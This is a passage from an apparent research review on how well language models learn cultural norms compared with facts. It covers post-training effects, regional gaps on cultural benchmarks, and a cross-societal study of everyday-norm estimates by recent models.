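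To find a direction for loyalty in a model's internal space, for example, they averaged the model's activity over about 200 short scenarios about loyalty and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about loyalty lay further along that direction than other posts.

All 35 combinations of base model and moral concern passed this test, so the models had learned the distinctions without post-training. But the test was easy to pass. In the weakest cases, a labelled post may have outscored an unlabelled one only slightly more than 55% of the time, when chance is 50%, and the researchers used whichever layer of the network separated the posts best.

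Post-training sharpened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama and for sanctity in a Mistral model, but blurred the distinctions for all five concerns in the smallest Qwen. When the researchers pushed a model along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily in 68 of 70 cases. The instruction-trained Qwen models' answers shifted two to four times less than those of their base versions, while the smaller Llama's and the Mistral model's shifted more after post-training. A moral distinction can therefore remain in a model while its influence on the answers changes.

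The questionnaire results are relevant to norm adoption, but only for broad moral concerns. The study had no questions about what any named society approves of. It included breaches of everyday convention, the category closest to a rule about presents, only as a comparison.

### How post-training sets a model's stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during post-training. They trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two popular instruction datasets, either WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic tasks). At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human checks 92% of the time.

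Training the smallest Llama on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly raised that probability, but it raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

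Preference training came next and had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances, training with direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization, which penalises departures from the earlier model more heavily, had almost no effect.

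These results concern norm adoption, because researchers asked the models for their own opinions. They show that models with identical pretraining can take different stances, a difference that no count of pretraining documents could predict. But Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on policy issues still closely matched their pretraining text after post-training. Both findings can hold if post-training mainly changes how often a model takes a side and does not change the order of its preferences. In any case, an assistant that has learned to be neutral or agreeable might give a host in Jakarta bland advice even if it could state the Indonesian rule.

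### What people approve of and what they do

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining over money and the prisoner's dilemma. They took the probability each model gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" and correlated it with the players' choices.

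The base model predicted better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons in games with only one round, and 62 of 90 in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to post-training rewarding answers that people approve of. People follow textbook strategy more closely when they play a single round, but over several rounds they bluff and retaliate.

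In theory, this kind of training reweights what the base model would have said:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, a base model has the host open the present at once in 60% of its completions and set it aside in 40%. If the reward from raters is higher by 1 for opening it than for setting it aside, and β is 0.5, the odds of opening it grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The share of completions in which the host sets the present aside then falls from 40% to about 8%, although the model has lost no knowledge of the custom. A prompt that mentions Indonesia could still bring the custom back if raters reward the Indonesian answer for such prompts.

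Shapira and colleagues argue that the knowledge survives, because a model that had simply deteriorated would do worse everywhere. But training could erase what a model had learned about retaliation and leave its knowledge of the textbook games intact. Their own results suggest the knowledge was lost, since the base model still won 105 of 108 comparisons when they told both versions to predict what a human would do. However, they didn't let the models reason first, so the knowledge may have been recoverable by other means.

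The study concerns what people do rather than what they approve of, so it doesn't directly measure knowledge or adoption of norms. Post-training might even improve models' knowledge of norms in societies that share the raters' views.

### Base and post-trained models on the same survey

Kim and Baek (2024) compared base and chat models more directly in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*. They gave 209 questions from the World Values Survey to both versions of Llama 2 and Yi, a Chinese model family, and named one of 55 countries in each prompt. The chat versions' answers correlated better with people's answers than the base versions' did, whereas one would expect the opposite if post-training hid cultural knowledge.

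Base models are generally worse at multiple-choice tests, which could account for some of the difference. The correlations were also across questions within a country, so a model could score well by knowing that people nearly everywhere condemn cheating on taxes, without knowing how any two countries differ. The evidence also conflicts, since Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Suh and others in which base models predicted opinions far better than post-trained ones. Borah and colleagues found that instruction training moved two models in opposite directions, which suggests that the effect depends on the developer's methods.

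### Can a prompt draw out what a model never learned?

Defenders of the rule for facts can correctly object that no prompt draws out what a model never learned, but a failed prompt doesn't show that the model never learned the norm. Anyone who had tested Jang and colleagues' model only with list entries would have wrongly concluded that it had learned no capitals.

A correct answer is also ambiguous evidence that a model learned a norm, because the model might have inferred it. GPT-4o may have placed Jordan correctly by combining what it had learned about neighbouring countries. The third view also risks being impossible to refute if its supporters can blame every failure on a bad prompt. It needs a prediction that could fail, most obviously that better prompts or reasoning should close most of the gap.

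So far, prompting has closed only part of the gap on norms. In Tao and colleagues' test, naming the country removed 35% to 39% of the average distance between the answers of GPT-4 and its successors and those of people in that country. For facts, reasoning narrowed the recall gap between popular and rare ones but left more than half of it. None of the cultural prompting studies here tested whether reasoning helps with norms, and the models Tao and colleagues tested are now old, so reasoning or newer models may still close the gap.

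The comparison that would decide is between the base and post-trained versions of one model, on the same norms, with and without reasoning. Kim and Baek came close, but without the reasoning. The prompts should name the society, and the base model should see a few worked examples, since it hasn't learned to follow instructions. The norms should differ from those of neighbouring societies, so that the model can't easily infer them. For rarely documented norms, the main possible results would have these explanations:

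| Base model | Post-trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails at first, succeeds with reasoning | Post-training made the norm harder to recall |
| Succeeds | Fails even with reasoning | Post-training overwrote the norm or buried it deeply |
| Fails at first, succeeds with reasoning | Fails at first, succeeds with reasoning | Pretraining encoded the norm, but recall is difficult |
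| Fails even with reasoning | Fails even with reasoning | Pretraining probably never encoded the norm |

Researchers could run this test on an OLMo model and also count the training documents that mention each norm. The counts would matter even if every failure were a failure of recall, because rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones even when a model has encoded both. If the same is true of norms, a model could have encoded all of Indonesia's customs and still have the most trouble recalling the ones people seldom write about.

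## Do tests of norms show the same regional gaps as tests of facts?

If models learn norms the way they learn facts, they should get norms wrong for the same parts of the world as facts, and by a similar margin. Several research teams have tested models country by country on national statistics, everyday habits or etiquette. The teams didn't design these tests to be compared with one another, so comparing their scores can easily mislead.

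### National statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 statistics about each of roughly 200 countries. The figures come from the World Bank, an international development lender, and include population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions. One question asks what percentage of a country's people have access to electricity. The prompt shows the model a worked answer for Switzerland and tells it to reply with a number only. The score is

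error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. If 50% of people have electricity and the model answers 40%, the error is 0.2. There is no chance score, because the answer could be any number.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, about one and a half times as high. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. Error also rose as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income countries.

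Some of this gap may have little to do with how often text mentions a country. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer 100% for Norway without having learned anything about it. The measure also gives more weight to small differences when the true number is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, an answer of 0.2 counts as an error of 0.5, but the same 0.1-tonne difference counts as a much smaller error for a country that emits 8 tonnes per person.

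The regional gap also depends on which country the worked example uses. For the 15 open models, the gap in average error between North America and sub-Saharan Africa was 0.169 with Switzerland as the example, 0.129 with Colombia and 0.087 with Mali. Switching from Switzerland to Mali cut this gap by about half and the gap in median error by about a third, though Moayeri and colleagues call the reduction slight. Models that have learned little about a country may rely on the figure in the example, and a Swiss figure is a poor guide to the figure for Chad.

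The questions about poor countries don't seem to be inherently harder. When a model from Cohere could search the web, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap in error between country income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models, but other tests of facts have found similar regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025), which covers notable events in 23 regions, found that models recalled more about richer and more developed countries. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model studied checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, models of all families and sizes did worst on Africa and Asia. South America was among their best regions, so the divide isn't simply between rich and poor. North America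 accounts for 78% of that test's questions, which leaves far fewer for comparing the other continents.

### Everyday habits

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024) tests knowledge that people in a country share but seldom write down. One of its 500 questions is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", with the country's name replacing "your country". About five people from each of 16 countries or regions answered every question. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer from the people in that country or region, so the chance score is close to zero. An English multiple-choice version uses answers from other countries as the three wrong options, so chance is 25%.

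Averaged over 16 models, short-answer scores in each region's own language ranged from 79% for the United States and 69% for Spain to 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. This gap is much wider than the one for national statistics, but a model that scores poorly on Ethiopia may have learned little about the country, or it may just write poor Amharic. Models did better on Ethiopia when the questions were in English.

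Comparing the two Koreas separates these problems, since both sets of questions are in Korean. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points lower on the North than on the South, and most of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South. Inferring facts about the North from data on the South would produce this kind of error. However, the reference answers for North Korea are less certain than the others, because the researchers couldn't find enough people who had spent more than half their lives there.

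Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the test to 33 pairs of language and culture and ran it as a competition. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, on some of the new questions:

| Country | Short answers in English | Short answers in a local language | Multiple choice in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.0% | – | 90.3% |
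| France | 67.4% | 78.6% (French) | 97.4% |
| Ecuador | 61.2% | 53.2% (Spanish) | 99.2% |
| Ireland | 60.0% | 41.0% (Irish) | 91.1% |
| Egypt | 58.2% | 64.6% (Arabic) | 94.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 54.4% | 61.4% (Arabic) | 89.4% |
| Japan | 54.0% | 66.4% (Japanese) | 89.0% |
| Morocco | 43.4% | 31.2% (Arabic) | 84.9% |

The question format changes the gap more than anything else in the table. Australia is 29 points ahead of Morocco on short answers in English but only 5 points ahead on multiple choice, or about 7 after correcting for lucky guesses. A model that can't produce the usual Moroccan answer can apparently often recognise it among three foreign ones, much as models recognise facts that they fail to recall. The multiple-choice version is also easier because the researchers dropped questions on which a country's annotators all disagreed.

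Language also has a large effect. GPT-4.1 scored 19 points lower on Ireland in Irish than in English, although the questions concern the same people's habits. Scores for Egypt are higher than those for Morocco by 33 points in Arabic and by 15 in English, so more than half of the Arabic gap comes from the language or from the way software marks the answers. When one team in the competition had people mark its Persian answers, its score rose by 18 points.

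The English scores also don't simply follow how much people write about a country. GPT-4.1 scored lower on Japan than on Egypt or Ecuador, even though Japan must be far better documented in English.

The best-ranked team on short answers gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 a library of regional material to consult. In English it scored 71.4% on Australia and 47.8% on Morocco. The gap had narrowed by only about 5 points. Some teams did far better on the original questions, with perfect scores for China and nearly perfect ones for Ethiopia. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models on the answers, which have been public since 2024. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia may therefore seem to have closed only because the answers were in the training data.

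### Etiquette

Unlike those two tests, *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests what people approve of. It uses 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, which GPT-4 wrote from entries in the Cultural Atlas. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, or answer "neither" if the country's norms don't apply to the story. For Egypt the answer is no, because guests there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. A model that always gave the same answer would score about a third.

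The researchers varied how much help the prompt gave. It could name the country, add a general value, or state the rule itself. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three kinds of story:

| Help in the prompt | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 48% |
| Country | 49% | 54% |
| Country and value | 60% | 58% |
| Rule | 87% | 81% |

Only the second row comes close to measuring whether a model has learned a country's norms and can use them. In the last row, the prompt contains the rule about leaving food, so the model only has to detect that Michael broke it. The 87% score therefore measures reading comprehension and isn't comparable to the scores for snacks or statistics.

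The value reveals less of the answer. In the Egyptian story, it is respect and appreciation for the host's effort, and a reader from elsewhere might well think Michael showed both by finishing everything.

Naming the country improved GPT-4's score by only 5 points and Mistral's by 6, so the models either knew little about national etiquette or hardly used what they knew. Most of their correct answers came from something that didn't depend on the country, such as a general sense of politeness. A regional gap could therefore arise because Western stories fit that sense better, even if the models had learned equally little about every country's rules.

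Rao and colleagues found a regional gap when they grouped the countries into zones from the map of values that Tao and colleagues also used. The best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on stories from the African-Islamic zone, which includes Saudi Arabia. Weaker models did badly on stories from every zone. Bigger models and better preference training helped most with norms from English-speaking and European countries. The rule for facts also predicts this pattern.

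But a lack of knowledge can't explain why the gap also appeared when the prompt stated the rule. The African-Islamic stories may be harder to follow, or their labels may contain more mistakes. The people who checked a sample of the stories came from the United States, Mexico and India. Models also misapply rules stated in the prompt. In one story, a guest brings 11 roses. The rule calls for an odd number of flowers other than 13, but GPT-3.5 classified the gift as unacceptable. The models did worst overall on stories about gifts, probably because the rules for gifts are so detailed.

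Rao and colleagues chart the results by zone but don't state the size of the gap in their text. The English-speaking zone has only 209 stories and the African-Islamic zone 687, so at an accuracy of around 60%, a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be sampling error. Single countries have about 35 stories each, too few for a useful ranking.

The models in this test are also old. A more recent test by Arif and colleagues draws on the same Atlas, but its higher scores don't show that newer models are better, because the models chose between two options instead of three.

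### Four kinds of cultural test

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, reviewed 20 cultural tests and sorted them by what each treats as culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts and traditions that a model can recall, such as foods and holidays.
- **Preference:** attitudes that a group shares, usually taken from surveys or from annotators' combined judgments.
- **Dynamics:** how people act and speak in a particular situation, as in a story or a conversation.
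- **Bias:** stereotypes about groups that appear in a model's answers.

They class the etiquette stories as a test of preference. They place the questions about everyday habits under both knowledge and dynamics, although naming a snack doesn't seem to involve dynamics. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is another test of knowledge and covers 45 regions. On its hard version, the best models scored between 28.7% and 61.5%, compared with 92.4% for people. That range reflects differences between models, not the gap between regions.

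A wrong answer means something different in each kind of test. A model that doesn't name a common Moroccan snack has failed to recall one. But if it rates Michael's empty plate as acceptable, it may have learned the Egyptian rule and still class the behaviour as harmless. A regional gap in a test of preference can therefore reflect the model's default standards as well as what it has learned.

In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how often models mention different countries without being asked about them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o open requests, such as which dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. The answers featured the United States far more than any of the other 28 countries, while Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. A model could have learned a great deal about Indonesian food and still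 rarely mention it unprompted.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six recurring flaws in cultural tests. Several directly affect regional comparisons, including treating a country as one culture, treating a few annotators as its representatives, and ignoring disagreement. In the test of everyday habits, an average of only 3.2 out of 5 annotators gave the most popular answer to a question. Annotators in Northern Nigeria said "I don't know" nearly five times as often as those in South Korea, so the questions suited some places better than others.

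### When the wording moves the answer

Many tests of preference take their questions from values surveys. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave similar answers for all countries, near the middle of nearly every scale. Such answers would match any country whose average answers were also near the middle, so the study adjusted its accuracy measure to account for this.

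Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether survey-style tests measure anything stable. They tested three assumptions behind such tests:

- **Stability:** the result reflects the model and doesn't depend on how the researchers present the questions.
- **Extrapolability:** a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will also agree with it on others.
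- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view.

They concluded that the survey-based methods have significant limitations and called for routine robustness checks. Nguyen and Ahmad's results on prompt tone give the same reason for caution.

An unstable score doesn't always make a regional gap unstable, because researchers put the same wording to every country. Suppose that a country's score with one wording is

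score = m + a + b

- m is the country's average score over all wordings.
- a is the shift that this wording causes for every country alike.
- b is the extra shift that it causes for this country only.

Subtracting one country's score from another's removes the term a and leaves the true gap, which is the difference in m, plus the difference in b. If b varies randomly, averaging over n wordings divides its typical size by √n, so 25 wordings reduce it to a fifth. Averaging doesn't remove distortions that all the wordings share, such as the effects of making the model choose a number from 1 to 5.

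In the experiment with worked examples, which tested facts, Sub-Saharan Africa had the higher error whether the example was Switzerland, Colombia or Mali, but the size of the gap depended on the example. Averaged over all three, the gap was 0.128, about a quarter smaller than with Switzerland alone.

The Western default that Tao and colleagues found in survey answers remains when those answers are averaged over different wordings. But it describes the answers models give when nobody names a country. It doesn't show whether models also estimate some regions' values less accurately than others', which is harder to determine.

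### The same regions side by side

At least national statistics and everyday habits can be compared across the same regions. The table below groups GPT-4.1's short answers in English by World Bank region. The errors on national statistics are averages for 19 of the 20 models, excluding GPT-4. The "ratio" columns divide each region's figure by the one for Europe and Central Asia.

| Region | Statistics: mean error | Ratio | Habits: wrong answers | Ratio |
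|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 1.00 | 40.6% | 1.00 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 1.18 | 38.8% | 0.96 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 1.28 | 52.6% | 1.30 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 1.30 | 48.0% | 1.18 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 1.33 | 34.0% | 0.84 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 1.44 | – | – |

For South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, the two ratios are fairly close. East Asia and the Pacific is the clear exception, with the second-highest error on statistics but the fewest wrong answers on habits. The choice of countries probably explains much of this difference. The new questions about habits cover Australia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan, while the statistics also cover the region's poorer countries and small island states. Ecuador alone represents Latin America, and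 Sri Lanka alone represents South Asia.

The new questions don't cover Sub-Saharan Africa, where the gap in statistics is largest. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) point out in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a good score on such a test shows only that a model has learned about the cultures in it. The ratios also compare different things, since an answer about a snack is either right or wrong, while an error on a statistic is measured by its size, such as 0.4.

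The etiquette stories don't fit into the table, because their zones cut across the World Bank's regions and nobody has published a comparable figure for them. A fair test would cover facts and norms for the same countries in the same format. For each of 50 countries, researchers could write one four-option question about a statistic and one about a rule of etiquette, taking the wrong options from neighbouring countries. The chance score would then be the same for both subjects, and a model couldn't score well by recognising the region.

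The regional gap for norms seems to run in the same direction as the gap for facts. That conclusion is only moderately secure, because it depends mainly on one set of stories and on models from 2024 or earlier, and because part of the gap remains when the prompt supplies the norm. How the two gaps compare in size is unknown. A small gap would prove little, because one model's gap between Australia and Morocco was more than five times as large when it had to produce the answers itself as when it answered multiple-choice questions.

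## Are the norms of less documented societies estimated less accurately?

Comparing regions is easier when people in every society rate the same behaviour. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Eriksson and colleagues used these ratings to test OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt, they named a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating that people there would give. They averaged five answers to each prompt.

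Earlier comparisons between countries, such as Ramezani and Xu's, mostly covered broad values or a few contested moral issues. The new study didn't measure how much text exists about each society, so the Human Development Index has to serve as a proxy.

### Too alike and often out of order

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, and it can be wrong about which of them are stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues measured these two errors separately:

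compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey averages across societies

cross-cultural accuracy = correlation across societies between the model's estimates and the survey averages

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a compression of 0.4 but a perfect accuracy of 1, because its estimates are proportional to the actual ratings. A model that estimates 0, 1 and −1 has the right spread, so its compression is 1, but it puts the societies in the wrong order, so its accuracy is −0.5.

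The researchers averaged both measures over the 150 scenarios. For each society, they also compared the model's 150 estimates with the survey's 150 averages. The table gives the results, averaged over societies where necessary. The last column is the model's average rating minus people's average rating, so a negative number means the model was too strict.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Correlation within a society | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
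|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

The high correlations within a society are weak evidence that the models have learned that society's norms, because a model that gave every society the same 150 ratings would also produce high correlations. Such a model would have no cross-cultural accuracy. The four models tested had little, with accuracy below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

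Random error in the survey explains only a small part of this. Despite that error, a perfect model would still reach a cross-cultural accuracy of about 0.90. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises accuracy to 0.26–0.40, and correcting the survey's spread raises compression to 0.47–0.54.

Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey did, so they aren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Yet they understate the difference between Ethiopians and Swedes. Compression also stayed well below one when the researchers asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is, or used a scale from 0 to 100.

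In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the survey averages than 82% of respondents' ratings were. For the other three models, the figure was between 46% and 58%. As in the American study, this comparison favours the models, because respondents gave their own opinions rather than estimating the average. The differences between societies are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer than 99% of respondents in one society and only 4% in another.

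### Kissing and talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. These are GPT-5's results for six of the 15 behaviours, each averaged over ten situations. The last column shows how often survey respondents, when asked why somebody might object to the behaviour, chose "vulgar" rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacking sense".

| Behaviour | Cross-cultural accuracy | Objections about vulgarity |
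|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The other three models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the link with vulgarity in GPT-5's answers, then publicly registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models. It held for all three, even after accounting for societies differing more on some scenarios than on others. Scenarios that people find inconsiderate showed no such advantage.

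One possible reason is that people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. Newspapers and travel guides often mention countries where couples shouldn't kiss in public, but hardly anyone writes about where it is rude to read a newspaper. This would fit the rule that models learn rare facts poorly.

The results fit equally well with the model inferring norms from other facts about a country. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, individualistic morality was associated with weaker religious belief and with relative tolerance of vulgar behaviour. A model that had learned only how religious each country is could therefore rank countries roughly correctly on kissing, without any training text about kissing there. Religion is less useful for predicting where people object to someone reading a newspaper. With only 15 behaviours,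 the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The models' estimates of past norms show a similar contrast. For 26 societies, the researchers had a comparable survey from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate the ratings at both times. GPT-5 got the direction of change right in 52% of scenarios, whereas always guessing "more permissive" would have been right in 56%. Its estimates of how much the ratings changed had a correlation of 0.24 with the measured changes, but −0.08 without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. The spread of headphones is a well-known change, and apparently almost the only one that GPT-5's estimates reflected. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with correlations of 0.46 with those scenarios and 0.35 without them.

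### Poorly documented or just unusual?

At first sight, the models estimate the norms of less developed societies less accurately. To compare societies, Eriksson and colleagues first removed each model's average bias in each society, so that being too strict about everything there would not count as error on particular scenarios. GPT-5's remaining error ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies. Among the 85 societies with a development score, error fell as development rose, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77.

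The regional averages show the same gap. Within a society, the correlation between estimates and survey averages was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West, depending on the model, and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. The gap depends on the measure, though. GPT-5.4's error was almost the same in the West (0.93) and Africa (0.94) before the researchers removed the average bias, but lower in the West (0.66) than in Africa (0.81) afterwards.

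Scarce text is only one possible cause. Two features of the survey data also make a society's averages harder to match, and both are more common in less developed societies. One is atypicality, or how far a society's pattern of ratings is from the average pattern elsewhere. The other is a narrow spread of ratings, meaning that a society's averages for the 150 scenarios are fairly close together.

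A model's estimates can be less accurate for a society whose average ratings have a narrow spread. Suppose people in one society rate two scenarios −2 and 2 on average, while people in another rate them −1 and 1. A model that estimates −2.2 and 2.2 for both societies is off by 0.2 points in the first and 1.2 in the second, even though it has learned nothing specific about either. The models' ratings vary too much between scenarios and too little between societies, so they should make this kind of error often.

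The researchers therefore estimated the effect of development while holding the other two features constant. The first column below gives the simple correlation between development and error. The other three columns give coefficients from one regression per model, with all variables scaled to the same standard deviation. A development coefficient of −0.14 means error falls by 0.14 standard deviations when development rises by one standard deviation and the other two features stay the same. Without those controls, this coefficient would equal the simple correlation, so the first two columns can be compared directly.

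| Model | Development alone | Development, with controls | Atypicality | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 | 0.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | 0.15 | 0.49 | −0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about four-fifths of the link with development disappears, and the remainder is small but statistically significant. For the other two models, the remaining link is indistinguishable from zero, and GPT-5.4's coefficient has the opposite sign.

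Of the three factors in the table, the spread of ratings matters most and is the least understood. A society's average ratings may lie close together because its members disagree and their high and low ratings cancel out, which would be a real feature of its norms. The averages may also lie close together because people there avoid the ends of the scale or answer carelessly, in which case part of the models' apparent error comes from the survey.

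These results weaken the case that models know less about poorer societies, but they don't refute it. Development and the spread of ratings correlate at 0.71, so a regression on 85 societies can't cleanly separate their effects. Development is also an imperfect proxy for the amount of text. Finally, the regression adds the effects of development and atypicality, whereas in the earlier shrinkage illustration they multiply, so scarce text increases error most where norms are unusual. A better test would check whether atypicality raises error less in well-documented societies.

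Whatever the cause, users asking about a less developed society get less accurate estimates on average. The cause matters to developers, because collecting more text won't help much if the errors come mainly from models exaggerating the contrast between scenarios.

### How much of each region's difference the models recover

A more direct test uses the slopes that Eriksson and colleagues calculated for each society, which estimate w, the weight that the shrinkage formula gives to evidence about the society itself. If Ethiopians rate a scenario 0.8 points below the world average and the slope is 0.25, the model typically places them 0.2 points below. These are the averages by region:

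| Model | West (38 societies) | Latin America (14) | Asia (22) | Africa (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

No model recovered more of the West's differences from the common pattern than of Africa's. If models learned more about a society's peculiarities when trained on more text about it, the slopes should be steepest in the West and shallowest in Africa. The models may make larger errors in Africa because African societies differ more from the common pattern, not because the models capture a smaller share of that difference.

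This is probably the strongest evidence in the study against the rule for facts, but it has weaknesses. The African averages are uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The West also includes places that can't have much text written about them, such as Gibraltar and Martinique. And sampling error may flatten the Western slopes most.

Sampling error would have to be severe to hide a large Western advantage. GPT-5's slopes for the West and Africa are equal. For the true Western slope to be twice the African one, sampling error would have to account for at least half of the variation in Western societies' measured differences from the average. Across all societies, it accounts for about a fifth. The West could still have a modest advantage.

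### The American default

All these estimates came from prompts that named a society. When the prompt didn't name one, three models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were slightly closer to the ones it gave for Australia, with the United States second. The distance from the closest country's ratings was only 0.11 to 0.20 points.

In the models' own estimates, the United States ranked between 40th and 81st most typical of 90 societies, so the default is not simply a world average that happens to resemble America.

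But the default is closer to how the models portray Americans than to how Americans actually answer surveys. When the researchers compared the default with the survey data instead, the United States was only between the 4th and the 24th closest society, depending on the model. The default may therefore fit several other societies better than it fits even the best-documented one.

### Algeria, Saudi Arabia and the language of the prompt

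Comparisons between countries can be distorted if people understood a translated question differently. Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoids this problem because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries. If a model were perfect, regressing its estimated differences on the surveyed differences would give a slope of 1. The models' slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

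A model would produce this result if it treated the two countries as examples of one Arab culture, whether because its training data contained too little about each or because it didn't use what the data contained. The amount of Arabic text can't help explain the result, since it is the same for both countries.

Prompting the models in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, raised cross-cultural accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the models' estimates differ more between societies. However, much of the added difference didn't match the actual differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6's compression went from 0.41 to 0.82, close to the right amount of spread, but its accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

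In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, each model answered about all four countries in all four of their languages. Two models matched the surveyed differences more closely when asked about each country in its own language than when asked in English, but the other two did not. Changing the language can evidently shift a model's ratings without making them more accurate.

### Student samples and reasoning

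On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. This could distort the comparison between rich and poor countries. Where few people go to university, students may differ more from everyone else, so a model that correctly described the wider population would appear wrong.

Eriksson and colleagues found that student averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples, but a high correlation is expected because students make up most of those samples. A better check was to ask GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its accuracy against the students' ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary prompt, so a mismatch between students and the public doesn't explain much of its poor performance. The samples also agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys on values, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85 for belief in God,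 gender equality and freedom of choice.

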